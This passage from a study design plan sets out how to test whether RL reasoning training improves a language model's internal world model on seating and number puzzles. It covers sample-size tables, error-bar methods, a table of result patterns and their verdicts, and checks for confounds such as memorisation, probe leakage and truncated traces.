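2r √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

| Scores to tell apart | Different puzzles for each model | Same puzzles, r = 0.5 |
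|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 385 | 193 |
| 0.60 and 0.63 | 4,126 | 2,064 |
| 0.60 and 0.84 | 52 | 27 |

The effect of the trace is easy to detect, but detecting the effect of the weights takes thousands of puzzles. With only 193 puzzles, the 3-point difference in the grid would have a confidence interval from −3.9 to 9.9 points, which is compatible with either no improvement or a large one.

The no-trace condition takes little compute because each answer is only one name, so the team could use 5,000 seating puzzles there and generate traces for a random 500 of them. If r is 0.5, the interval for the 3-point difference is 1.7 to 4.3. By the team's rule, that would mean training improved the immediate answers, but by too little to matter. The 2-point difference between the models when both read RL-Zero-Math's traces would still be undecided, with an interval from −1.1 to 5.1.

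Variants of one puzzle don't count as independent items. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a benchmark with 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages, for 2,500 questions in all. The standard error was 1.62 points when he grouped the versions of each problem and 0.86 when he treated every question as independent. If grouping the puzzle variants raised the standard error by the same ratio, the team would need about 3.5 times as many items, or about 1,360 instead of 385. The answer measure avoids this problem because each pair of versions counts once. For other measures, the team should resample whole puzzles when it calculates error bars, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with paraphrased questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles both paired and grouped comparisons.

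The team can also reduce the noise from random sampling. When the model answers without a trace, the team can read the probability of the right name directly from the model's output. When the model writes a trace, the team can generate several traces per puzzle and average the results. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are), because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions.

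### What each pattern would mean

The table lists the main patterns and the answer each one supports. "Better" means better than both the base model and the short-answer control.

| Pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Without a trace, RL-Zero-Math is better on state, consistency and answers in both domains, and steering works | Training improved what the weights represent |
| The same, but only on number puzzles | The improvement is limited to subjects close to the training problems |
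| Without a trace, state and consistency are equal, but RL-Zero-Math is better on use and answers | Training taught the model to use what it already represented |
| Without a trace, all four measures are about equal, and both models improve by similar amounts with RL-Zero-Math's trace | The trace carries most of the coherence |
| Both models do well on ordinary puzzles but fail after small edits, probes barely beat a random network, and steering has no effect | Both models rely on shortcuts |
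| RL-Zero-Math answers better without a trace, but state, consistency and use are equal | Undecided: it may have a better shortcut, or a representation that the probes miss |
| Only RL-Zero-Math benefits from its trace | Undecided: its weights may be better, or the text may be unfamiliar to the base model |
| Think SFT is better without a trace, but RL-Zero-Math is not | Undecided about rewards: the teacher's traces or the larger training set could explain it |
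| RL-Zero-Math is better than the base model but not the control | No evidence of an effect specific to reasoning training |
| All models score near 100% or near chance | Undecided: the puzzles are too easy or too hard |

The invented grid fits the fourth row if the other measures agree, for example if probes read 48% of the places correctly in the base model and 49% in RL-Zero-Math. If steering worked much better in RL-Zero-Math, the third row would also explain part of the result.

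Testing for shortcuts requires an extra set of puzzles, some with relevant edits and others with irrelevant edits. About 400 of each would be enough to detect a 10-point difference between the models.

### Warning signs

Several mistakes could produce a convincing but false result. Most of them leave a trace in the data:

| Mistake | How it would show |
|---|---|
| A model recognises the puzzle | Accuracy falls with unusual names, the old answer survives a changed clue, or traces are unusually short |
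| The probe learns the task by itself | It also does well on a network with random weights |
| The wording gives away the answer | A classifier that sees only the words does as well as the probe |
| A model fails the output format | Many replies contain none of the six names, and the score is below chance |
| Traces are cut off | The end marker is missing, and wrong answers cluster at the length limit |
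| The content of the trace doesn't matter | Accuracy stays the same with a trace from another puzzle |
| A model reasons in the no-trace condition | Replies are longer than one name |

Format failures are a particular risk with base models. Ettinger and colleagues found that simple prompts worked much better than templates with thinking tags when they trained from the Olmo 3 base model, which had seen little text with such formatting. A team that used the tags for every model could mistake the base model's format failures for a poor world model. The safest way to score an immediate answer is to compare only the probabilities of the six names, which should preferably be single tokens.

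An answer's wording can reveal whether it is correct, even in an established benchmark. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the right answers in HaluEval were usually short names or phrases, while the false ones were long sentences, so they had GPT-4o shorten the false answers before training their probes.

To detect reasoning traces that are cut off, the team should save the model's output as token IDs, as *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) does, because converting it to text can remove the marker that shows where the reasoning ends. These markers differ between models. If a model has none, the team has to decide before the study how to identify the end of the reasoning.

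The test with another puzzle's trace matters because models can learn to write irrelevant traces, as in the maze experiments. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports the same result for school mathematics, where a model trained on swapped traces solved 82% of problems like those it was trained on. A model trained on traces with 30% of their sentences shuffled never wrote a valid trace but solved 75% of harder problems, compared with 25% for a model without traces.

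Two further runs test the whole procedure. In the first, the team generates two sets of traces from the same model and compares them as if they came from different models. The differences should be close to zero. In the second, the team adds the solved arrangement to the prompt. The probes and the answers should then be almost perfect, and if they aren't, a low score elsewhere is weak evidence about the model. A pilot with about 100 puzzles would reveal most of these problems. The team should leave those puzzles out of the main study, because it will have adjusted its prompts and probes to fit them.
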